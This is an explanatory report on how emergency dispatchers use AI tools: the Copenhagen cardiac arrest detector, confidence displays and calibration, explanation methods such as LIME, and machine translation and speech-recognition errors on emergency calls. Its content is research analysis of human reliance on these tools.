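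About 65 dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts over the 16-month trial. If they shared them evenly, each saw about 40, or one every 12 days, so the number of alerts is unlikely to have tired them. It is more plausible that they lost trust in the alerts, because about 33 of each dispatcher's 40 would have been false. One way to check would be to see whether dispatchers' responses to alerts changed during the trial, but Blomberg and colleagues do not report this.

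In the Swedish trial of a tool for ranking patients, Spangler and colleagues checked whether dispatchers' compliance with the tool's advice changed over time. They estimated that the odds of a dispatcher following the advice fell by about 2% a month, with a confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 0.1% rise, and interpreted this as no evidence of a trend. But the trial doesn't rule out a slow decline. If the estimate is accurate, compliance would drop from 81% to about 77% in a year.

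Forty alerts are also too few to learn much from. By the same estimate, about five of them were for confirmed cardiac arrests in the trial's main analysis, or seven counting arrests that the team excluded for other reasons. The dispatcher recognized the arrest on most of those calls. Dispatchers would best learn to take alerts seriously by dismissing one and then finding out that it was correct, but this could have happened on only 22 of the analysed calls, about one for every three dispatchers.

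A dispatcher could learn from those 22 calls only if someone told them how the calls had ended, and neither Copenhagen nor Oslo had a structured way of doing so. One Oslo dispatcher told Jamtli and colleagues that it was very rare to find out what had been wrong with a patient. The Oslo centre had until recently reviewed real calls with each dispatcher once a year, but it stopped because of the workload. Even with complete feedback, a dispatcher who knew that 7 of 40 alerts had been true could conclude only that the long-run share of true alerts was probably between 9% and 32%.

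People can learn to interpret an AI system's confidence under better conditions than dispatchers have. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged over many trials whether an AI was correct, given the confidence it displayed. They became more accurate even when the researchers had distorted the confidence or reversed it, so that high numbers meant the AI was probably wrong. People can't discover such a reversal without learning how the cases turned out, and dispatchers seldom do. Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will learn, either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

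A dispatch centre can work out how reliable the alerts are for its dispatchers by linking alerts to ambulance records. Every few months, it can tell everyone how many alerts were true and how many cardiac arrests had no alert. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work suggesting that such figures would influence how much dispatchers trust the alerts. In one study, people's trust was affected by both the model's stated overall accuracy and the accuracy they observed, but hardly at all by the confidence score attached to each prediction.

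### Callers for whom the detector worked less well

A single accuracy figure for a centre can hide large differences in how well the software works for different callers. Zicari and colleagues heard in a workshop that the Copenhagen detector missed more cardiac arrests when the caller didn't speak Danish, had a heavy dialect, or was away from the patient, for instance in another room or driving to the scene. The developers had trained the model on Danish speech alone. The software turned some calls in other languages into meaningless Danish, but a dispatcher who speaks English or German can follow some of those calls.

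In the later error study, Blomberg and colleagues found a language barrier in 23% of the cardiac arrests that the model missed. In 31%, the caller had described a completely different condition, which better speech recognition would not fix.

These are shares of the missed arrests, but a dispatcher would need the miss rate for each kind of caller. Calculating that requires knowing how common language barriers were among all arrest calls, which the study's abstract doesn't give. If they affected one in ten, the detector would have caught about 64% of the arrests in those calls and 87% in the rest. If they affected one in twenty, it would have caught only about 29% of the arrests in those calls.

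On a call in broken Danish, an alert may still be worth following, but a blank screen is weak evidence that the patient's heart is beating. Nothing on the display indicated this to the dispatcher.

### Ways to show uncertainty

A yes-or-no alert like Copenhagen's is quick to read, but it shows only whether the model's probability has crossed a threshold. The threshold also reflects somebody's judgement of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A centre can choose it deliberately only if it knows how the detector performs at different settings. *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, a retrospective study of cardiac arrest calls, set out to show this by testing several false-positive rates.

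Showing the probability itself would let the dispatcher apply the threshold that suits the situation. But the probability would have to be calibrated, and none of the 11 model-building studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed had checked calibration.

A model that is well calibrated on test calls can easily be miscalibrated on live ones. Iversen and colleagues tested their Norwegian stroke model on 2,980 calls, of which 684 (23%) concerned a stroke. With a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, about 54% of its stroke predictions on those calls were correct. Live calls contain far fewer strokes. The centre in Bergen takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and the study counted 831 stroke patients over two years whom the centre had been the first to assess. These figures suggest that roughly 0.7% of calls concern a stroke. At that rate, only about 3% of the model's alerts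 would be correct. A displayed "50%" that was accurate on the test calls would mean about 2.5% on live ones, unless the developers corrected it for the rarity of stroke.

Dispatchers might also misread a correct probability. A cardiac arrest alert marked "18%" could look like a reason to do nothing, even though it may be a strong reason to act under the threshold rule. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* adjusted a calibrated model's probabilities to correct for how people perceive them. It used prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge odds and weigh losses, and reported that people's decisions improved. But the user then sees a number chosen for its effect on them rather than the model's best estimate.

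Graded alerts are a compromise. A lower grade could prompt the dispatcher to ask about breathing again, and a higher one to send help immediately, which would reflect the different time and resources the two actions take. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* reports that only 24.9% of a Danish model's stroke predictions were correct, compared with 17.1% for call handlers. A lower grade might be useful for predictions like these, which justify a further question more easily than an ambulance.

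A system could also give no verdict when it has too little information. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors complained that AI tools always produce an answer, even when a doctor would remain unsure. Conformal prediction is one way to avoid this. The developer chooses a level of reliability, such as 90%, and the software gives a set of answers that will include the correct one at least that often. For a cardiac arrest detector, the set could contain "arrest", "no arrest" or, when the software can't rule out either, both.

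The drawback is that "don't know" can become the usual answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used the method to predict premature births from the womb's electrical signals. The sets included the correct answer about 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them contained both possible answers. A dispatcher who receives a set must still decide what to do, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to act on one.

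Conformal prediction also gives no protection on unfamiliar calls. Its guarantee holds only on average across all calls, and only if new calls resemble those the developers used to set it up. A model could meet its 90% target across the city while failing most callers who speak little Danish. Those calls need a separate check, such as whether the software can process the language being spoken. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher would have known to disregard the blank screen if the software had shown a short notice that it could not follow the conversation. Dispatchers could have received a similar notice when the software was down.

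### Displayed confidence under time pressure

Whether these displays help depends on how people use them under time pressure, which tends to make people rely more on a machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. The researchers measured how far each person moved from an initial estimate towards the AI's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found the same tendency among people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person.

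More reliance on AI is an improvement only if people rely on it when it is right, so an experiment has to count both how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both counts for dermatologists. They switched to correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%), so they usually kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

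Many studies of displayed uncertainty measure something less useful than whether people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could also see where the model was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Saving about seven seconds would matter in an emergency call, but the physicians could have become faster and more trusting without getting better at spotting errors.

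High confidence can do harm when the system is wrong. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* gave people workplace decisions with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They answered 45.1% correctly after wrong advice with low confidence and 40.4% after wrong advice with high confidence. However, the effect of confidence was not statistically significant (P = .066), and the two groups of questions differed in other ways.

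Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In an experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants' self-confidence drifted towards the AI's confidence, and the effect could last after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct reduced this drift. Dispatchers get no such feedback, so the drift makes double counting worse. An alert displayed with high confidence raises the dispatcher's own suspicion, which then seems to confirm the alert.

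Better calibration of an AI's confidence scores doesn't reliably help the people using them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* cites one study in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated, and another in which they did better when the scores were skewed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* similarly concludes from earlier research that showing confidence helps people adjust their trust but is not enough to improve the decisions they make with the AI.

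None of these experiments involved an emergency call, but the Swedish trial tested a confidence display in live dispatch, with discouraging results. The screen marked the recommended patient in red when the model's confidence was high and in orange when it was low, with the cutoff set so that each colour would cover about half of the cases. Dispatchers accepted red and orange advice about equally often, even though the red advice was more reliable. Always following the advice would have put the patient with the worst vital signs first in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones.

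Spangler and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed all the red advice but kept their own decisions in the uncertain, orange cases, the right patient would have come first in 71.8% of cases. That is almost as many as if they had followed all the advice (72.2%), and more than they actually achieved (68.3%). It is unclear why they did not use the colours this way. Red and orange both commonly signal a warning, and the trial did not compare them with any other display.

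## Whether an explanation helps a dispatcher judge an alert

Dispatchers in the Swedish trial could tell from the colours how confident the model was, but not why it had picked one patient over another. An explanation gives the reason for an output, such as the words in a call that triggered an alert. A dispatcher who sees "blue lips" highlighted might catch a mistake by asking whether the patient has been lying in the snow. Most experiments so far suggest that people seldom use explanations this way.

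### Readable models, explanations and confidence scores

Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. For example, a cardiac arrest detector might give three points if the caller says the patient isn't answering, three if the patient isn't breathing normally and one for blue lips, and raise an alert at four points. A dispatcher could work out the reason for any alert by adding up the points. Amann and colleagues call such models interpretable, and their examples include logistic regression and decision trees.

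The Copenhagen detector was a neural network, which does too many calculations for anyone to follow. To explain one of its alerts, developers would need a second program that tests the detector and infers from the results which words mattered. Because this explanation is inferred, it can be wrong even when the alert is right.

A confidence score gives no reason for an alert. Highlighted words do, but the same words could accompany a probability of 20% or 90%.

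A model can be opaque because its details are secret, because its users lack technical knowledge, or because the model itself is complex. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) takes this distinction from Jenna Burrell. All three reasons applied in Copenhagen, so even if the company had published every detail of the detector, a dispatcher could not have traced an alert back to its cause.

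A model can be hard to interpret even when its inputs are easy to read. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the Chinese city of Nanning that predicts from dispatchers' notes which patients will be critically ill. For transparency, the model checks the notes only for 300 common pairs of Chinese characters. But it combines them through many decision trees, so the researchers still needed a separate method to estimate afterward how much each pair contributed. A highlighted pair could also mislead a dispatcher, for example if the pair for "breathing" were highlighted without the "no" just before it.

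### How software finds the words behind an alert

Amann and colleagues suggest LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a widely used after-the-fact method, for the Copenhagen detector. LIME makes many copies of the call's transcript, deletes different words from each and runs them all through the detector. It then fits a simple, readable model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. This model scores each word by how much it raised or lowered the detector's probability, and the screen can highlight the words with the highest scores.

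Suppose a caller has said "not answering" and "blue lips", and the detector produces these invented probabilities of a cardiac arrest:

| Phrases left in the transcript | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 70% |
| Only "not answering" | 40% |
| Only "blue lips" | 30% |
| Neither | 5% |

Deleting "not answering" lowers the probability by 40 points if "blue lips" stays in and by 35 points if it doesn't, an average of 37.5. For "blue lips", the average is 27.5. If all four copies count equally, the simple model is

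probability ≈ 3.75 + 37.5 × (not answering) + 27.5 × (blue lips), in percent,

where each bracket is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it isn't. For the full call this gives 68.75%, close to the detector's 70%.

The approximation is worse when words matter only in combination. Suppose the detector gives 70% for a call with both phrases and 5% for a call with only one or neither. The simple model assigns each phrase 32.5 percentage points and predicts 21% for a call with only one, where the detector gives 5%. A dispatcher who saw both phrases highlighted could wrongly conclude that either one alone would have raised the percentage.

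A real transcript has too many words for LIME to try every combination, so it tests a random sample. To be useful, it would have to finish within seconds. LIME can run the detector without access to its inner workings, so the company's secrecy would not have ruled out using LIME, though Amann and colleagues think the company's cooperation might have allowed better methods.

Such methods can reveal when a model is repeating what the dispatcher already thinks. Wenstrup and colleagues hid words from their Danish stroke model to see which most affected its output. "Blood clot" and "left" ranked high, as expected, but the top word was "ambulance", which occurred in 1,680 of the 1,897 calls the model classified as strokes. The calls came from a medical helpline that rarely sends ambulances, so the word often meant the call-taker had already recognized something serious. The researchers suspect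 the model had learned to mimic the call-takers.

This could be the most useful kind of explanation for a dispatcher because it would show when an alert is based on the dispatcher's own words.

### The Copenhagen detector with and without explanations

Amann and colleagues, who included two of the people who had initiated the detector, compared it with an imagined version that explained its alerts. They drew on four workshops and published research. Nobody built the version with explanations, so they could only argue what would probably happen, not test it.

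| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The case for using the detector rests on trials that cover every kind of caller, including all dialects. It should give no prediction when it can't understand the speech. | Software such as LIME highlights the words that mattered. The developers must check that the explanations are accurate as well as the alerts. |
| Human factors | Dispatchers have to trust the detector before there is evidence that it helps them. Training can present the evidence so far. | Dispatchers can compare the detector's reasons with their own. They need a display they can grasp at once, and training in its limits. |
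| Role in the decision | Every alert looks equally certain, and the dispatcher can only defer to it or not. | The detector acts as a second opinion that the dispatcher can weigh. |

Any trial of a black-box system can show a benefit only if dispatchers act on its alerts, but they have little reason to trust the alerts enough to do so until a trial has shown a benefit. Amann and colleagues believe this problem affected the Copenhagen trial, though it did not measure trust.

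Their main argument concerns the detector's role in the decision. It can be set out in five steps:

1. The detector shows an alert or nothing, without a reason or a confidence level.
2. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert therefore has no information for judging whether that alert is right.
3. Without such information, the dispatcher can only obey the alert or ignore it.
4. A tool supports a decision only if its user can weigh the output and reach an informed decision.
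5. The detector therefore drives the dispatcher's decision and does not support it.

Amann and colleagues take the term "algorithm-driven" from the German Data Ethics Committee, which uses it for human decisions that an AI system has greatly narrowed. They conclude that well-validated explanations would make the detector a real support tool.

The second step is too strong. A dispatcher who knows that about 18% of alerts are true has a reason to take an alert seriously without simply obeying it. That rate is the same for every alert, so it can't show which ones are wrong, but the dispatcher can also ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. Amann and colleagues say the protocol required this. If the caller now says that the patient is sitting up and talking, the dispatcher can dismiss the alert without knowing what triggered it.

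Repeating a question can give a dispatcher evidence about the patient, while highlighted words only show what the software responded to. The software could highlight "not answering" both for a patient in cardiac arrest and for one who is drunk and asleep. Callers' answers can be wrong, but the detector also relied on what callers said, so an explanation of its output would contain the same mistakes.

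Dispatchers' decisions hardly changed in the trial, so it is also odd to say that the detector drove them. Amann and colleagues even suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision, but this overlooks the false alerts. By the earlier estimate, obeying every alert would send about 28 ambulances to patients without an arrest for each additional arrest identified. The detector also needed a skilled dispatcher to ask the questions whose answers it analyzed, as Wenstrup and colleagues stress about their stroke model.

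Highlighted words could still help a dispatcher in two limited ways that a general error rate cannot. They could draw attention to something the caller said while the dispatcher was typing. They could also show that the speech recognition had transcribed a word incorrectly, in which case the dispatcher could safely discount the alert.

### Three views on whether explanations are necessary

Some researchers think that proven accuracy is enough. Doctors prescribe certain drugs because trials have shown that they work, even without fully understanding why. On this view, a dispatcher needs good evidence that the detector works for callers like the one on the line, and an explanation adds little. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a proposal that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.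 Explanations also carry risks, since a company could choose ones that make a biased product look fair.

The Copenhagen result does not fit this view well. The detector was as accurate on live calls as on recordings, but dispatchers did not do significantly better with it. Accuracy may be necessary for an alert to help dispatchers, but it was not enough there.

Those who consider explanations necessary point out that average accuracy doesn't show which particular alerts are wrong. Developers can use explanations to find flaws, as the example of the word "ambulance" shows, and a dispatcher who has to justify a decision needs reasons for it. Amann and colleagues argue that there would be no valid objection to explanations that were sound, well validated and easy to understand. Such explanations are difficult to produce. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, warns that most methods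 aim to make a system look more interpretable than it is.

A third group accepts the need for reasons but thinks that only readable models can provide them. An after-the-fact explanation of an unreadable model comes from a second model that sometimes disagrees with it. If the two always agreed, the second could replace the first. With a readable model, the dispatcher would see the actual reasons for an alert, and the loss of accuracy might be small. Wenstrup and colleagues tried several more complex designs for classifying calls, and none did better than their relatively simple neural network, though even that network is not readable.

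A model has to be very small for anyone to read it during a call. A logistic regression with weights for thousands of words is transparent in principle but useless to a dispatcher who has only seconds to read it. A short points system like the one above would be easy to follow, but it would mostly repeat the questions dispatchers already ask, so it might not find many of the arrests they miss.

Experiments can settle part of this dispute by testing whether people who see the reason for a wrong output are more likely to notice that it is wrong.

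### What experiments have found

The newest evidence suggests that explanations do not help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also received written explanations. People with explanations followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without). They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, against 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

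People still made 2.9 percentage points more correct decisions with explanations, because the advice was usually right and they followed more of it. But most of the Copenhagen alerts were false. If explanations changed dispatchers' behaviour by the same amounts and 18% of alerts were true, dispatchers would act on about 0.8 more true alerts and 1.9 more false ones per 100, or about one more wrong decision overall. That could still be worthwhile if a missed cardiac arrest is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, but a centre could get the same effect by telling dispatchers to follow more alerts.

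Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed two separate AI verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. They chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as a reason to follow the advice, and they overruled wrong advice less often with this display (35.8%) than without it (41.9%). Several highlighted phrases on a dispatcher's screen might persuade the dispatcher in the same way, even though they all come from one conversation.

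Doctors can also be persuaded by evidence that seems to support a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did.

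The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some of this gap may have other causes. For example, physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have judged its sources more favorably. A citation is also evidence for an answer rather than an explanation of how the model reached it. Still, the physicians were often misled even though they had time to read the sources, so a dispatcher who has to judge a highlighted phrase during a call may also be misled.

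Nicolson and colleagues tested a model with the explanation built into it. It estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with images from its training. The average error of ten clinicians fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and with ten people the study could have missed a modest benefit. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident, but some did worse with them. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' experience, predicted who would benefit.

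*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) probably describes the experiment closest to emergency dispatch. In a simulated triage, 32 physicians each estimated the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients. They spent about three minutes on each patient and revised their estimates after seeing advice from what they believed were two AI systems. Both gave the same advice, but one added a chart of the factors supposedly behind it, using values the researchers had generated at random.

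The physicians moved about a third of the way towards the advice with or without the chart (31% with it and 35% without). Months later, those who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with the chart at 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4. The meaningless explanation had left a better impression without affecting how far the physicians followed the advice. The study did not measure whether they caught wrong advice, though some had questioned details of the chart.

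Explanations can also affect how long people take. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health workers who agreed with the model took a median of 38 seconds when it gave an explanation and 48 when it gave only a score. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The explained cases always came last, so practice may account for some of the faster agreement. Even so, the pattern is a bad fit for emergency calls, because dispatchers most need a quick answer when an alert seems wrong. At the Oslo dispatch centre, the median assessment in missed stroke calls lasted 55 seconds, according to Jamtli and colleagues.

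Explanations can also confuse people. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, a system predicted whether lung cancer would return and explained its predictions by showing similar patients. Seven of the ten participants said the examples confused or misled them.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes an experiment with a more favourable result, in which clinicians given explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But an overall score can rise just because people follow more advice, as it did with the used cars, and the review also lists this experiment among those that found signs of over-reliance or similar biases. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' existing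 attitudes to AI had a more consistent influence than explanations did. In 10 of 11 studies, those attitudes affected whether clinicians accepted AI advice.

### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians still want explanations. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people working mostly in intensive care and emergency departments in Atlanta. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights.

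Darla and colleagues interpret the gap between these two figures as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency. But the two questions measure different things. A clinician can believe that explanations would increase trust and also have good reasons to think current systems are unreliable. Trusting those systems more would be a mistake if they didn't become more reliable. The clinicians seemed aware of this danger, since 79% said that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk.

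In follow-up interviews, 7 of 11 participants preferred a mock alert with a full explanation and a link to the evidence over a short recommendation. One nurse wanted a short version first, with studies to read "when I actually have time", which a dispatcher does not have during a call. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, which seems to conflict with the unanimous support for transparency. But the alerts differed in several ways, so it is hard to know which differences people were responding to.

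The interviews in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* suggest that people want explanations more for some decisions than for others. A nurse thought an alert about moving a patient to another bed needed less explanation than one about a difficult diagnosis. A senior doctor said a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again. Thinking again is sensible if plausible explanations are usually true, but the random chart in the triage experiment shows how easily a false one can seem plausible.

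Ambulance crews have talked more about trust than about explanations. For *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence* (Leonardsen, Hardeland and colleagues, 2025), 24 ambulance workers in Norway and Sweden tried an AI stroke detector on simulated patients. Most said they would give its result less weight than their own assessment. Several of the Swedish participants doubted they should trust it, and most of the Swedish pairs would not feel confident taking a patient somewhere other than the hospital solely because it had found no stroke. The interviewers asked whether participants trusted the result but had no set question about explanations, so the participants' silence about explanations doesn't mean they had no use for them.

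How much people say they trust advice is also a poor guide to whether they will follow it when it is wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

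### What nobody has tested on live calls

No published study appears to have given dispatchers explanations for AI alerts during live emergency calls. Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the Copenhagen dispatchers made so little use of the alerts, so it is still a guess that they wanted reasons. It is also unknown whether dispatchers can read highlighted words while listening to a frightened caller, or would notice if the words were their own. The most important open question is whether explanations would help dispatchers dismiss false alerts without also dismissing true ones.

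A trial could test whether explanations help by randomly assigning each flagged call to a plain alert, an alert with the words that triggered it, or an alert with words picked at random from the call. Comparing the last two groups would show whether dispatchers were using the explanation or merely responding to the presence of one. In Copenhagen, 64.5% of false alerts received a full response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points from that rate, a trial would need about 1,500 false alerts in each group. The total of about 4,500 is slightly more than the 4,283 that the Copenhagen trial collected in 16 months. Detecting a small change in the number of cardiac arrests recognized would take far longer because true alerts are much rarer.

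## Translations, transcripts and summaries that the dispatcher cannot check

A dispatcher who doubts an alert can question the caller again and understand the answer without the software. But if the caller speaks a language the dispatcher doesn't know, the new answer is translated by the same software that may have made the mistake, and a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a correct one.

### Checkable and uncheckable outputs

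A person can check an AI system's output if they have time to compare it with something that doesn't come from the same system. A dispatcher who has just heard an English-speaking caller can compare the transcript with the caller's words, and the summary with their memory of the call. An ambulance crew that receives only the summary can't make either comparison. When the call is translated, the dispatcher hears the original but can't understand it, and the caller may never see the English.

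Police1 overlooks this difference when it recommends live transcripts with automatic translation as a way to "verify accuracy in real time", especially for callers who speak an unfamiliar language. A dispatcher can verify the transcript of someone who talks too fast in English, but if the caller speaks Nepali and the dispatcher doesn't, the dispatcher can verify only that the English on the screen makes sense.

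Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or to give such evidence too little weight. It is one cause of over-reliance, and Lee and colleagues call for training and safeguards against it in dispatch centres. It is more likely when output is hard to check, because people tend to skip checks that take a long time and seldom find anything. Dispatchers also have less contrary evidence in these cases, since they may realise from the caller's next words that an alert was false, but not that a translation was wrong.

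Fluent output can make errors harder for a dispatcher to notice. A human interpreter who is struggling may hesitate or ask the speaker to repeat something. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes text from large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's writing. Many users have had no training in where such tools fail. For *Critical Language Barriers*, Nunes Vieira surveyed 2,520 British professionals in fields such as health care, policing and emergency services. A third had used machine translation at work, and 72% reported no training.

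Two trials suggest that users' opinions may depend on what they can check. *AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) describes ten European pilots organised by EENA. In Trento, Italy, call-takers had live transcripts on about 2,500 emergency calls, which they could compare with what they heard, and they rated the transcripts poorly. In Ludwigshafen, Germany, dispatchers used translation software on 600 emergency calls in other languages and were "highly satisfied". The products differed, and the German centre had previously relied on the languages its staff happened to speak, so the satisfaction may be well founded. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because few dispatchers could have recognized a fluent mistranslation. The pilot did reveal a more noticeable fault, in that the software sometimes switched between similar languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, in the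 middle of a call.

### A text-to-911 service in 55 languages

The most detailed account of dispatchers using translations they cannot check comes from Ohio. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 centre in a city of 900,000, where people have been able to text in English since 2019. The service was for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and anyone who couldn't safely speak. The city later added machine translation and advertised it in 55 languages.

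Downing, a social worker who leads a team of advocates for immigrant and refugee survivors, wanted to know what to tell clients, but the publicity was little help. One local report presented texting as a replacement for interpreters, although the centre prefers voice calls and already provides interpreters for them. No press coverage listed the 55 languages, so the team had to get the list from the centre. They found that it left out some of the county's most common languages. Messages in non-Latin scripts would go through only on AT&T's network.

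At the end of September 2025, Court and Downing visited the centre with two colleagues, a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker, who had brought phrases from real text messages. The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that Arabic speakers rarely use for texting. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most of the area's Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. The Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed, a difficulty that someone texting in an emergency would also face.

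The dispatcher's screen showed the original message and the English translation. The person texting did not see the translation, the language the software had detected, or any notice that a machine was translating. Only the dispatcher saw the English, and the dispatcher was less able than the texter to compare it with the original.

The centre's managers had little more information than the dispatchers. Their software supplier had given them no evaluation data or quality assurance. It advertised that it used Microsoft's Azure service to detect and translate languages, and staff said that Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. The supplier's representative said the tool was meant to speed up the response for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. No human translator reviewed the messages during or after an exchange.

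Court and colleagues tested the service in only two languages and give no error rate, so the study can't show how often translations were wrong. It does show that an hour with local speakers could have exposed serious faults before launch. If Nepali in Latin letters comes through untranslated, the dispatcher knows something is wrong and can look for an interpreter. It is more dangerous if the software treats dialect Arabic as the standard language and produces a plausible but wrong English sentence. The paper doesn't report which of these the dispatcher would have seen.

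### How often transcripts are wrong

Software that translates or summarizes a spoken call often starts from a transcript, so errors in speech recognition carry over. The usual measure is the word error rate. It counts the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N.

In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a speech recognizer transcribed 484 words of noisy audio from body-worn cameras. It replaced 84 words, left out 46 and added 27, for an error rate of 32% (157 ÷ 484).

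Few researchers have tested speech recognition on real emergency calls. *AI-based approach for transcribing and classifying unstructured emergency call data* tested three recognizers on 100 calls in Portuguese, and Lee and colleagues cite another study that used simulated French calls. *EgoEMS* (2025) compared four recognizers on ten recordings of emergency medical conversations. Two later studies of calmer speech provide a comparison. *Does Recording Hardware Matter for Clinical Speech Recognition?* (Tran, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used re-enactments of 35 primary care visits. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) used transcribed phone calls in which doctors arranged urgent transfers of patients with suspected heart attacks.

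| Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls in Portuguese | 42% to 60% | *AI-based approach for transcribing and classifying unstructured emergency call data* |
| Simulated emergency calls in French | 36% with a general model, 16% with another model trained on similar calls | Lee and colleagues |
| Body-worn cameras | 32% | *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* |
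| Emergency medical conversations | 31% with the best of four models | *EgoEMS* |
| Re-enacted primary care visits | 17% to 21% (medians of six systems) | Tran and colleagues |
| Phone calls between doctors | 1.6% | Wrenn and colleagues |

The languages, software and scoring rules differ, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Wrenn and colleagues checked just six calls and ignored filler words and slightly misspelled surnames. Even so, a supplier's error rate from calm speech is a poor guide to how its product will perform on a call from a busy road.

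Noise accounts for some of the difference. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, added background sounds to 99 computer-voiced German dialogues and ran them through six speech recognizers. Compared with the quietest setting, the word error rate was 6 percentage points higher when the speech was only slightly louder than the noise, and 20 points higher when the noise was louder. The sound of a crowded indoor space reduced accuracy the most, with errors such as "intranasal" for "intravenous". Real callers may be harder to transcribe than computer voices, which don't sob or gasp.

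Accents can matter even more. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites an error rate of 89% for Jamaican Patois, which fell to 30% after researchers trained the model on Caribbean speech. The usual rate for standard English is below 5%. *TRIDENT* also argues that callers under stress revert to stronger dialect, which training on broadcasts would not cover.

An overall error rate doesn't show which words are wrong. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 speech recognizers on 480 recordings and found that the error rate for whole conversations did not always reflect the error rate for symptoms. Moser and colleagues calculated a separate error rate for medical terms, but they counted only diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and left out everyday phrases such as "no pulse", which callers are much more likely to use.

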